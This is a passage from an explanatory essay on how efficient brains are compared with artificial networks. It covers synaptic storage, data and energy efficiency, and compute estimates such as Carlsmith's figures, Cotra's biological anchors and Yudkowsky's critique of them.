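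The argument about wires held up less well. Cannell treated a wire as a row of tiles that copy bits to one another, and Steven Byrnes objected that wires don't work this way. In his example, the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. The signal travels so fast that the voltage rises along the whole wire together. Since the parts of the wire are never in different states, nothing gets copied from one to the next, and Landauer's limit doesn't apply in the way Cannell assumed.

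Another entrant gave a numerical counterexample, a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. At the manufacturer's rated losses, the cable turns 906 milliwatts of a 1-watt signal into heat, but it could still carry about 160 billion bits per second, according to the standard formula. The heat works out at about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower bound. The example shows that the bound is not a law of physics for wires in general. It doesn't show that a brain or a chip could reach that figure, because a coaxial cable is much too thick for either.

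According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Byrnes, Ege Erdil and the users DaemonicSigil and spxtr each won $150. The prizes rewarded new and substantial technical arguments, whether or not they were right. The organiser, who described his assessment as a layman's, had been very sympathetic to Cannell's position and had given a talk about it. By the end he was much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

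We therefore don't know how close neural hardware is to the best possible. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, a physicist who studies the thermodynamics of computing, presumes from the brain's high energy use that evolution has made it very efficient. But he says we are "basically clueless about how the brain's computation works", and so can't even state precisely what it would be efficient at.

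One of Cannell's trade-offs bears on the surplus and doesn't depend on his model of wires. A device with a fixed power supply can move only so many bits per second between its memory and its processing units. It can read a small memory often, as a graphics chip does with its fastest memory, or a huge memory slowly, as the brain does. Cannell thinks the huge, slow memory is better for a learner because it can store a long history of observations. This would explain why the brain has so many synapses that are each active only every second or two. It wouldn't explain why most of their storage seems unused, because people keep only a minute fraction of what they observe. A slow memory ten thousand times smaller would still hold what they keep and take less energy to maintain.

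## How efficient is neural software compared with trained artificial networks?

By most estimates the connectome holds only a small fraction of the information it could, which suggests that the brain's neural software gets very little out of each synapse. How it compares with trained artificial networks depends on which resource we measure. A learner might need few connections to store what it knows, few examples to learn it, or few operations and little energy to use it. A design that needs less of one of these often needs more of another.

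### Bits stored per connection

Zheng and Meister calculated that a person holds at most 4 × 10^10 bits, which is an average of at most 0.0004 bits for each of 10^14 synapses. Byrnes's most generous estimate gives 0.008 bits per synapse, and Thomas Landauer's memory tests give 0.00001.

This is easier to measure in a language model, because researchers can choose exactly what the model has to learn. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained networks on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. Specifying one of 300 universities takes about 8 bits, specifying one of 67,200 dates takes about 16, and specifying everything about one person, including the name, takes roughly 50. They calculated the least information a network must contain from how well it predicted these facts.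 Networks of many sizes and shapes levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter, so a network with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of just under 4 million people.

"Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3, Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws" estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined, but this is true only of the facts in those sources. They contain about 20 billion words, and storing their exact wording at one bit per character would take around 100 billion bits, seven times what such a model could store.

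In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on random strings of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 2,048, so each string carried 704 bits. A network can predict a random string only by memorising it, because no part of the string helps to predict the rest. As the researchers added strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off. For a network with 6.9 million parameters, the limit was 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. The networks averaged 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.8 with 32-bit weights. The researchers regard these figures as lower bounds, because a better training method might find weights that store more.

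The result depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter for another small network that had to memorise random labels.

| Network | Bits per connection |
|---|---|
| Language models, random strings | 3.5 |
| Language models, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 |
| Language models, each fact seen 100 times | 1 |
| Small network, random labels | 0.8 |
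| Language models, each fact seen 100 times among mostly useless text | 0.05 |
| Brain, Byrnes's estimate after considering savants | 0.008 |
| Brain, Zheng and Meister's lifetime maximum | 0.0004 |
| Brain, Landauer's estimate | 0.00001 |

By Zheng and Meister's figure, a well-trained language model stores about 5,000 to 9,000 times as much information per connection as a person does. This largely restates the ten-thousandfold surplus, since the models' 2 to 3.5 bits per connection are close to the 4.7 bits that a synapse might hold. But language models also show that a learning rule can store 2 bits or more in nearly every connection of a large network and retrieve them. The estimate of the brain's capacity is calculated from the sizes of synapses under a microscope, so it leaves open whether any learning rule could fill so much of that capacity.

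Even a full network leaves some of its hardware unused. When Allen-Zhu and Li reduced each weight to 8 bits, it still stored 2 bits, but at 4 bits it stored only 0.7. Together with the results for 16-bit and 32-bit weights, this suggests a network needs about four to eight times as many bits of hardware as it stores. A similar overhead in the brain would explain less than one of the four orders of magnitude.

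The networks' storage per parameter also drops steeply under conditions closer to a person's. To reach 2 bits per parameter, a network had to see each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. When it saw each fact 100 times and seven-eighths of the training text was useless, it stored about 0.05 bits per parameter. People meet most facts only a few times, among much else that they have no reason to remember. If brains learned the way these networks do, such conditions could reduce their storage by a factor of 40 or more, or at least 1.6 orders of magnitude. We shouldn't add this to the 43-fold loss from simple Hebbian learning, because both describe what a poor learning rule fails to store. Brains clearly don't learn in quite this way, since people can remember a striking fact after hearing it once. The networks also did much better when a label, such as a website's name, was put in front of the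 useful text, which reduced the loss from useless text from twentyfold to twofold.

A more basic reason for the difference, as in Hinton's comparison of people with chatbots, is that the networks were exposed to different amounts of information. DeepSeek (2026) trained its V4-Pro model, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter. A 13-year-old who has heard 100 million words has heard one word for every million synapses. No learning rule could extract 2 bits per synapse from that. The brain's low figure is therefore weak evidence that its learning rules store information poorly, though it does show that most of the brain's capacity goes unused.

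A suggestion by Morris and colleagues seems to count against the idea that the brain's connectome is nearly empty. When they trained networks on real text instead of random strings, the networks memorised individual passages until they were full, and only then began to learn general patterns. One theory is that a full network has to share information between examples to save space. If that were the only way to generalise, people with nearly empty connectomes would remember every sentence and never learn grammar, but people tend to forget the wording and keep the gist. A shortage of space also can't be the only cause because Hinton's vastly oversized digit network learned general patterns while it had plenty of room to memorise.

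### Words heard and tokens read

Brains need far fewer examples than language models do. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), a report on a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, puts the number of words a child hears by the age of 13 at under 100 million. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million, and *Once Upon a Time* (2025) allows for as many as a billion. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 25 trillion words, if a word averages 1.3 tokens. That is 250,000 times 100 million, and 25,000 times a billion. The BabyLM report puts the gap at three or four orders of magnitude, which is now too low for the largest models.

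A model like DeepSeek's has also learned far more than any child, including programming and advanced mathematics, so the comparison overstates the gap in efficiency. A fairer comparison is how much text a model needs to learn one thing that children do well. *Reading Without a Reader* tracks how often small models assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair than to the ungrammatical one. After 300 billion tokens, more than 2,000 times the number of words a child encounters, a model with 160 million parameters was right 74 per cent of the time and one with 410 million was right 80 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Larger models would do better on the same text, so this comparison probably overstates the gap too.

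Another approach is to give a model only what a child hears. *Baby Scale* (2026) describes models trained on transcripts of videos from individual children's lives between the ages of 6 and 36 months. With more data, the models improved acceptably at grammar, but they improved less at word meanings and world knowledge than models trained on artificial text.

Children may also become better learners as they grow. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed parents' repeated reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in English, Norwegian and Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to the power κ. If children added up what they heard, and each hearing counted equally, κ would be 1, and a child 10 per cent older would have 10 per cent better odds. Frank's estimates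 of κ range from 10.6 to 13.3, and at 10.6 a child 10 per cent older has 2.7 times the odds. He then trained language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. Their κ, estimated from how their predictions of each word improved, was close to 1.

Frank offers two explanations for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, and the words they already know help them work out new ones. Only the second is clearly an improvement in neural software, and his data can't separate the two. The data also come from parents' reports of what their children say, so part of the acceleration may be in speaking rather than in knowing words. But the difference between children and the models is large, and it can be explained without assuming that the child has more connections.

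Children have other senses, which complicates all these comparisons. A child who hears "cup" can usually see one, so *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that a word heard and a token read may not be comparable at all. But sight can't explain most of the gap. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) notes that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, even if sight seems to speed it up. *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input* (2024) tested whether vision would let a model learn language from less text, and concluded that present training methods don't benefit from it. That may be a fault of the methods, and blind children still have touch, hearing and people who answer them.

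Another objection is that evolution has shaped a child's initial wiring and learning rules, while a language model usually starts with random weights. If we counted evolution as earlier training, the child's total would be enormous. But the genome can pass on at most 0.8 gigabytes of the result, so whatever it provides must be compact, such as a good learning rule or a tendency to attend to faces and voices. We would count a compact advantage of this kind as efficient software.

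The surplus of synapses could account for some of the child's advantage. But by the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would need about a twelfth of the data that a balanced one needs, and the gap is thousands of times larger than that. Better training methods could narrow it somewhat. In addition to the fivefold saving described earlier, *Pre-training under infinite compute* reports that its methods needed 17.5 times less data to train an existing model further on mathematics. Present models therefore use text inefficiently, but nobody has found savings close to the size of the gap.

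### Operations and energy per word

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that people and language models use per word. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and people in conversation speak about 200 words a minute, which comes to 6 joules per word. In public measurements on recent Nvidia chips, 12 language models used clearly less energy per word, assuming two tokens per word. Assuming 1.3 tokens per word would lower the models' figure by another third.

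The figure of 6 joules per word includes everything the brain does while a person talks, such as seeing, breathing and staying upright. Olin-Ammentorp argues that we should include these functions because a brain can't switch them off. That is reasonable for measuring the energy needed to keep a speaker going, but not for measuring how efficiently the brain handles language. If talking, like many tasks, adds no more than about 5 per cent to the brain's energy use, it takes at most about 0.3 joules per word, so including the other functions can raise the estimate twentyfold.

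The models' low figures also depend on batching, or answering many users at once. A chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory at each step, but one fetch can serve all the users. *More than MACs* gives the energy per token as roughly (mb + k)/b, where b is the number of requests, k is the energy for fetching the weights, and m is the energy each request adds. Suppose k is 30 joules and m is half a joule. A single user would then need 30.5 joules per token, but 60 users would need only 1 joule each. Batching has no counterpart in a brain, which has only one user and does not have to fetch weights.

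Energy per word also differs from energy per task, because many current models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. A brain uses 72,000 joules in an hour, enough to generate 72,000 tokens at 1 joule per token. For a task that takes a person an hour, the model uses less energy only if it finishes in fewer than 72,000 tokens, which it will do for some tasks and not others.

Learning seems to take much less energy in people than in the largest artificial networks. Olin-Ammentorp counts all the energy the body uses, at 100 watts, as energy for learning, and finds that 25 years of human life take about as much energy as training a model with 10 billion parameters. That is about 22 million watt-hours, while the largest training runs use billions. But a company can copy a trained model to any number of machines, whereas every person has to learn from the beginning.

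These energy figures depend on the efficiency of both hardware and software. Comparing the energy used per operation helps separate the two. Using 0.7 spikes per second and 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic operations per joule. Most of the 170 AI chips in a survey perform fewer operations per joule than the lower estimate, although some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it. If a typical chip uses more energy per operation than the brain but less per word, the model running on it must use fewer operations per word than the brain does.

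A rough count is consistent with this. With 100 trillion synapses, a brain has about 7 × 10^13 synaptic events a second, or 2 × 10^13 for each spoken word. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is a "mixture of experts", a model made of many sub-networks that uses only a few for each token. Because only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time, it does about 60 to 100 billion multiplications per word, excluding some of the computation that relates words to one another. The brain therefore has 200 to 300 times as many synaptic events per word as the model has multiplications. If only a twentieth of those events were involved in the conversation, the ratio would be 10 to 15. A synaptic event may also do the work of more than one multiplication. The brain's software may therefore use somewhat more operations than it needs, but this comparison is not evidence that it uses ten thousand times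 too many.

Mixtures of experts also show that a network can store a lot while using few of its parameters at any moment. Allen-Zhu and Li found that splitting a network into 32 experts reduced its storage capacity only 1.3-fold, although it used less than 9 per cent of its parameters for each token. So we can't tell how much the brain's synapses store just from the fact that they are silent most of the time.

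### How fast artificial software improves

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the number of operations needed to train a language model to a given standard had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace the improvement between 2012 and 2023 to particular inventions. They used Ho and colleagues' figure for the total improvement, which was 22,000-fold, or a halving about every nine months. They could account for less than a hundredfold from tests on small networks and a survey of other work. They attribute most of the rest to inventions that save proportionally more operations in larger networks, so efficiency may have improved much more slowly for small networks than for large ones.

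Estimates of how quickly models shrink disagree even more. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites a "Densing Law", under which ability per parameter doubles every 3.5 months, and gives the example of a 7-billion-parameter model in 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. But a tenfold reduction in three years means ability per parameter doubled about every 11 months. Doubling every 3.5 months would have shrunk models more than a thousandfold over the same period.

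Li argues that skills such as reasoning shrink in this way but facts don't, because nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure university from general principles. He asked models 1,400 factual questions, from well known to very obscure. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer ones of a given size did no better than older ones, within the margin of error. Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which favours a close link between size and score and so weakens the evidence a little. But the result fits the capacity experiments. If 2 to 4 bits per parameter is near the practical limit, storing a person's lifetime maximum would take 10 to 20 billion parameters, and better software wouldn't reduce that much further.

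When a smaller model matches a larger one, we learn that the larger one had more connections than the task required, but not how many connections the brain could do without. Hundreds of millions of years of selection may already have found the savings that engineers are finding now, or may have missed them altogether, so we can't assume that the brain's software is as inefficient as GPT-2's.

Small models also make up for having fewer parameters partly by using more training data or learning from a larger model. DeepSeek trained its smaller V4-Flash model, with 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion tokens, which is 113 tokens per parameter instead of 21. Other small models are distilled from a larger model, which has to be trained first. A child can't make up for having fewer synapses with a thousand extra lifetimes of conversation. To measure how much more efficient the brain's software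 could be, we would need a network that learned from a child's experience, matched the child's abilities and had far fewer than 100 trillion connections. No such network exists, and the models trained on amounts of data closest to a child's fall furthest behind in ability.

### Are neurons more than adding machines?

Every comparison so far assumes that a neuron adds up weighted inputs and fires if the total is high enough. In *Multi-State Neurons*, Worden (2025) argues that this model is wrong and makes connections look wasted when they aren't. A neuron is a living cell with a great deal of chemical machinery, and he finds it hard to believe that neurons evolved to use it only for growth and repair.

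He proposes that some synapses on a neuron act as controls. A spike arriving at one of them releases chemical messengers, which travel along the cell's internal fibres to the cell body. Reactions there produce other messengers, which travel out and switch off selected synapses. With N kinds of messenger, a neuron could have up to 2^N states, each with a different set of working synapses. At any moment most of the brain's connections would be off, and the rest would form a small circuit suited to the task.

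Worden's main evidence comes from the fruit fly's connectome. Neuroscientists often explain a behaviour by drawing a circuit in which a few neurons pass signals to one another. Worden calculated that a fly neuron receives synapses from 53 others on average, each typically providing about 2 per cent of the total. He calls this dilution, and argues that noise from the neurons' other inputs would drown out a signal going round one of these circuits. Groups of similar neurons don't seem to reinforce the signal either. In a sample of 8,000 neurons, about 7,500 had no close partner with similar inputs and outputs. If chemical states left only two or three inputs switched on, the circuits would work as drawn.

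Worden undercounts the fly's neurons, giving 65,000 where the published map has 139,255. That map's 2.7 million stronger connections work out to about 19 inputs per neuron, so each input's average share would be nearer 5 per cent, which is still fairly dilute.

But dilution is a problem only if one input has to determine what a neuron does. In a Hopfield network of 1,000 neurons, each input contributes about a thousandth of a neuron's total input, and the network still recalls its patterns. Language models work with diluted signals too. Worden's finding may be a good reason to distrust simple circuit diagrams, but it isn't evidence that neurons switch their synapses off.

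Worden's proposed mechanism would also be slow. He puts the distance from the cell body to a synapse at about 500 micrometres and the fastest transport at 10 micrometres per second, so a messenger would need about 50 seconds each way. That is too slow for a driver looking from the road to the mirror and back, the kind of switching that Zheng and Meister thought might need so many neurons. It might be fast enough for learning or for settling into a long task. Worden says he has no new experimental evidence and no working model, and presents the idea for others to test.

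More modest versions of this claim are better supported. Branches of a dendrite can combine their inputs in more complex ways than adding them up, and other chemical signals alter how strongly synapses respond. One biological neuron may therefore compute as much as several artificial ones, and comparisons that equate a synapse with a parameter may underestimate the brain's computation.

None of this would reduce the surplus of storage. If a synapse could be on in some states and off in others, and learning could set the pattern, the synapse would hold more than its 4.7 bits. Estimates of how much people know, from memory tests and lifetime learning, would stay the same, so the ratio of capacity to knowledge would grow. Worden's neurons could explain why so many synapses are idle at any one moment. If two or three of about 50 inputs are on, there are roughly 20 times as many connections as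 are active, or 1.3 orders of magnitude more. But the idle connections are used for other tasks, and the ten-thousandfold figure already assumes that every synapse is available for storage.

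## How is the compute for human-level AI estimated from the brain?

AI forecasters have long wanted a figure for the whole brain's compute, although nobody knows how much a single neuron computes. They usually give this figure in FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs per second. They can estimate running compute, the FLOP/s needed to use a finished system, fairly directly from the brain. Estimating training compute, the total number of operations needed for the system to learn, requires several more assumptions.

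The most thorough estimate of running compute is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than 30 experts, including Meister and Zador, and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any cognitive task the human brain can do, given the right software.

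### Counting spikes through synapses

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, which counts the operations needed to reproduce the signals that brain cells send each other. Processes inside a cell can affect behaviour only through the signals it sends, so a model that reproduces those signals can leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times per second. Multiplying the low ends and the high ends gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second. The simplest models use about one operation for each spike that reaches a synapse, but Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the real process is more complicated. The total is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

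Carlsmith also allows between 100 and 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for computing whether it fires, which for 10^11 neurons again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run equations that track the flow of ions through the cell membrane, and he expects many computational neuroscientists to think such detail unnecessary. He is less sure about learning, but thinks it could fit in the same range, partly because many of the processes involved are slow. Other chemical signals, other types of cell and local electric fields may all matter to the brain, but he doubts that they would add much to the total because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does.

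The range could still be too low or too high. One research group trained a deep network to imitate a single neuron in detail, and using such a network for every neuron would take about 10^21 FLOP/s. But if many neurons do much the same thing, a model doesn't need to include each one. The same kind of count might also overestimate the capacity of a human-made computer. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing. He adds that it is generally easier to show that an amount of compute is sufficient than that it is necessary.

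### Scaling up from what machines can do

We can estimate the brain's compute by taking the compute a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain and multiplying it by the size of the whole brain relative to that part. Hans Moravec did this with the retina, the layer of neural tissue at the back of the eye. He assumed that the retina's job was to detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer could do this with 10^9 calculations per second. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he estimated 10^13 calculations per second for the whole brain, ten thousand times as much, and predicted human-level AI by about 2010.

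The retina does more than Moravec assumed. It can anticipate motion, signal that something expected is missing, and adapt to different levels of light. Deep networks that predict the retina's output need perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. Scaling up from the retina to the whole brain adds more uncertainty, because the brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Moravec's figure for the retina therefore gives 10^12 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain and the deep networks give 10^16 to 10^20, so estimates based on the retina can differ by eight orders of magnitude.

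Carlsmith also made an estimate from the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10^9 FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle estimate assumes that fully human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s, and that it uses 1 per cent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 per cent of the brain. Scaling up to the whole brain gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s. He calls these assumptions "very made-up". The result is close to the estimate from counting spikes, but other guesses he considers reasonable would give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

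### Limits from energy and communication

Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, gives a possible ceiling on the compute needed to match the brain. The brain's 20 watts would allow at most about 7 × 10^21 erasures per second. If the brain did 8-bit arithmetic as a computer does, the ceiling would be about 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^19 with present designs for multiplier circuits. But the brain may not do arithmetic like a computer's, and in theory a machine can perform long calculations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the ceiling, though he doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

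Communication may limit a large computer more than arithmetic does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links in a huge random network. It counts each spike that crosses a synapse as one link followed. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses and 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, the brain follows between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 links per second. Leading supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they can follow per second, so a supercomputer that communicated as fast as the brain would typically have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. But that ratio reflects how engineers chose to build supercomputers, and the brain's could be very different. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100, a 2017 AI chip, and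 got 10^14 FLOP/s or less.

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Spikes through synapses | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Retina, with Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Retina, with deep networks | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Landauer's limit | at most 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication, compared with one AI chip | 10^14 or less |
| Communication, compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

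Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, and that the chance of needing more than 10^21 is less than 10 per cent. In 2020, ten V100 GPUs, at about $10,000 each, could together perform up to 10^15 FLOP/s.

Carlsmith warns that none of his methods finds the minimum FLOP/s needed. If the only brick bridge we know of contains 100,000 bricks, we can be confident that 100,000 is enough, but we don't know how many fewer would do. FLOP/s are also only one requirement, and memory is another. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich once simulated a brain whose synaptic weights would have taken up 10,000 terabytes. He didn't have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every step. Carlsmith also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him leaned towards low estimates.

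Later writers have often quoted his numbers without these qualifications. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) says his methods converge on 10^15 to 10^21, which leaves out the lower half of the range he finds most plausible. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses 10^15.

### Copying a brain instead of matching it

Estimates are usually much higher for brain emulation, which has a more demanding aim. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain through the same internal causes. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down. An emulation of her brain would contain that memory.

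The compute needed depends on how much detail a brain emulation has to include. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated about 10^15 FLOP/s for a model that lumps neurons together into populations, 10^18 for one with individual spiking neurons, and 10^22 for one that follows the electrical behaviour of each neuron in detail. Tracking the distribution of protein complexes inside the cells would take about 10^30. In the newest report, Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the necessary level of detail as an open question, so they haven't narrowed this range much.

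The main hardware bottlenecks in simulating mammal brains are now memory capacity and the connections between chips. Schons estimates in *Building Brains on a Computer* that a simple model neuron takes one to ten million operations per second. For 86 billion neurons, that is about 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s, close to Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for spiking neurons. Yet he thinks a human-scale simulation would need 20,000 graphics chips. At about 10^15 FLOP/s for a recent AI chip, that many could do at least 20 times the arithmetic the neurons require, but they would spend most of their time moving data.

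In the largest attempt so far, in 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 chips. The simulation ran at 1/120 of real speed. The model had an average of only 600 synapses per neuron, a fifth to a tenth of the real number, and the researchers extrapolated its wiring from a brain scan too coarse to show individual cells. These projects can show how much hardware a copy of the brain needs, but a machine that only has to think as well as a person may need much less.

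### From running a brain to training one

Training a network takes far more operations than using it once. ResNet-152, another image-recognition network, needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. Moravec's forecast covered only the hardware to run a mind. In a 2020 draft report, Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the training compute for "transformative AI", meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She started from several biological quantities, which she called anchors.

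The lifetime anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, and at 10^15 FLOP/s the total is

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

According to *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, a 2021 post by Byrnes, Cotra thought a computer would probably need about 1,000 times as much compute, or 10^27. Many existing models already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. She also found that human technologies typically take 1,000 to 100,000 times more energy to make than their natural counterparts, and 10 to 1,000 times more to run. After she ruled out very low values, her median for this anchor was about 10^28.

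Byrnes objects that this counts the inefficiency of computers twice. At 5 billion operations per joule, a computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s uses 200 kilowatts, ten thousand times as much as a brain. The conversion from synapses to FLOP therefore already accounts for the computer being a less efficient device. He thinks the right factor is well below one for engineers who understand how the brain learns, because they could program the method directly instead of simulating neurons. As an example, he describes a wave of activity travelling around a ring of 30 neurons. A simulation would have to follow every neuron and connection, but a programmer could produce the same rhythm with one line of code containing a sine function.

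Byrnes assumes a program that learns as the brain does. His objection holds for such a program, but nobody has written one. Current language models need thousands of times more words than a child does, so Cotra's factor of 1,000 looks reasonable for them.

For her neural network anchors, she used the brain to set the size of the model, then estimated how much training a model of that size would need. She again expected human designs to be worse than natural ones, though by a smaller margin, so she set the model's running compute at about 10^16 FLOP/s, ten times Carlsmith's figure. She estimated that a model with about 3 × 10^14 parameters would need roughly 10^13 training examples, based on how existing networks' need for data grew with their size.

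The total then depends on how long each example lasts. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains this "effective horizon length" as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change has made the system better or worse. The effect of a change shows up almost immediately in a model that predicts the next word, but might take months to show up in one that runs a company. If each example lasts 30 seconds, training takes 10^16 × 30 × 10^13, or 3 × 10^30 FLOP. Cotra combined ranges of values instead of single ones and got medians of about 10^31 FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10^34 for medium ones and 10^38 for long ones.

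For the genome anchor, she assumed a model with about 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, roughly the number of bytes in the human genome. Natural selection acts on a genome over a whole life, so each training example could last about 10^9 seconds. With one example per parameter, training takes 10^16 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds per example × 7.5 × 10^8 examples, or about 10^34 FLOP, not far from her median of 3 × 10^33.

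The evolution anchor adds up the computation in all the nervous systems that have ever existed. Tiny worms called nematodes are so numerous that they dominate the sum. If 10^21 of them are alive at any time, and each performs 10^4 FLOP/s, a billion years of evolution comes to about 3 × 10^41 FLOP. Cotra's median was about 10^41 FLOP. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that the anchor leaves out the computation needed to simulate the world in which the animals lived. Engineers could in principle repeat what evolution did, but they would need that computation too, so the anchor may not be a safe upper limit.

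Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5 per cent. In 2019 a computation of 10^24 FLOP would have cost about $10 million and used only ten times as much compute as DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft II. She reasoned that if that were enough for transformative AI, some rich company would probably have built it already. Byrnes replied that no company could have used a learning method that nobody had discovered. Cotra combined all the anchors with forecasts of spending, chip prices and better algorithms, and estimated a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay on the dispute that followed.

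### Do brains and machines use compute too differently to compare?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argues that brains and chips use computation in very different ways, just as they do energy. The brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts, because we know the two use energy so differently. In his view, comparing their computation seems reasonable only because we know so little about how either a brain or a future AI turns computation into thought.

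Yudkowsky thinks the compute needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, so a forecaster would need to know how that knowledge will grow and how much compute each level of it requires. The brain shows only how much compute evolution needed with its own methods. He is also confident that good engineers could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. A chip can perform a billion steps one after another in a second, while a neuron manages a few hundred at most. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one, but a slow parallel machine generally can't imitate a fast serial one.

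One reply is that AI systems have improved fairly steadily with more computation for years, whereas using more electricity does nothing by itself. If machines had reached insect-like abilities when they used as much power as an insect, and had improved steadily with more power since, then 20 watts would be a sensible anchor too. Another reply is that Cotra's calculation gives a rough upper limit and wasn't meant to identify the exact route to human-level AI. By the time a company can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, some company may well have done so or found a cheaper way.

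Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit requires the brute-force route to work, which he doubted. He suspected that a much larger version of GPT-3's design would level off not far above GPT-3. Language models have since become much more capable, though partly through new kinds of training and long chains of reasoning. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) finds that progress has been mostly smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed, with no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected. But it also finds that he was right that her dates were too late.

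Yudkowsky goes too far if he means that we can learn nothing about progress from compute. But the success of larger models supports extending AI's own trends more than it supports any particular figure from biology. The biological anchors are meant to show where on those trends to expect human-level AI, but they range so widely, from 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP, that almost any result would fall among them.

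### How the anchors have fared

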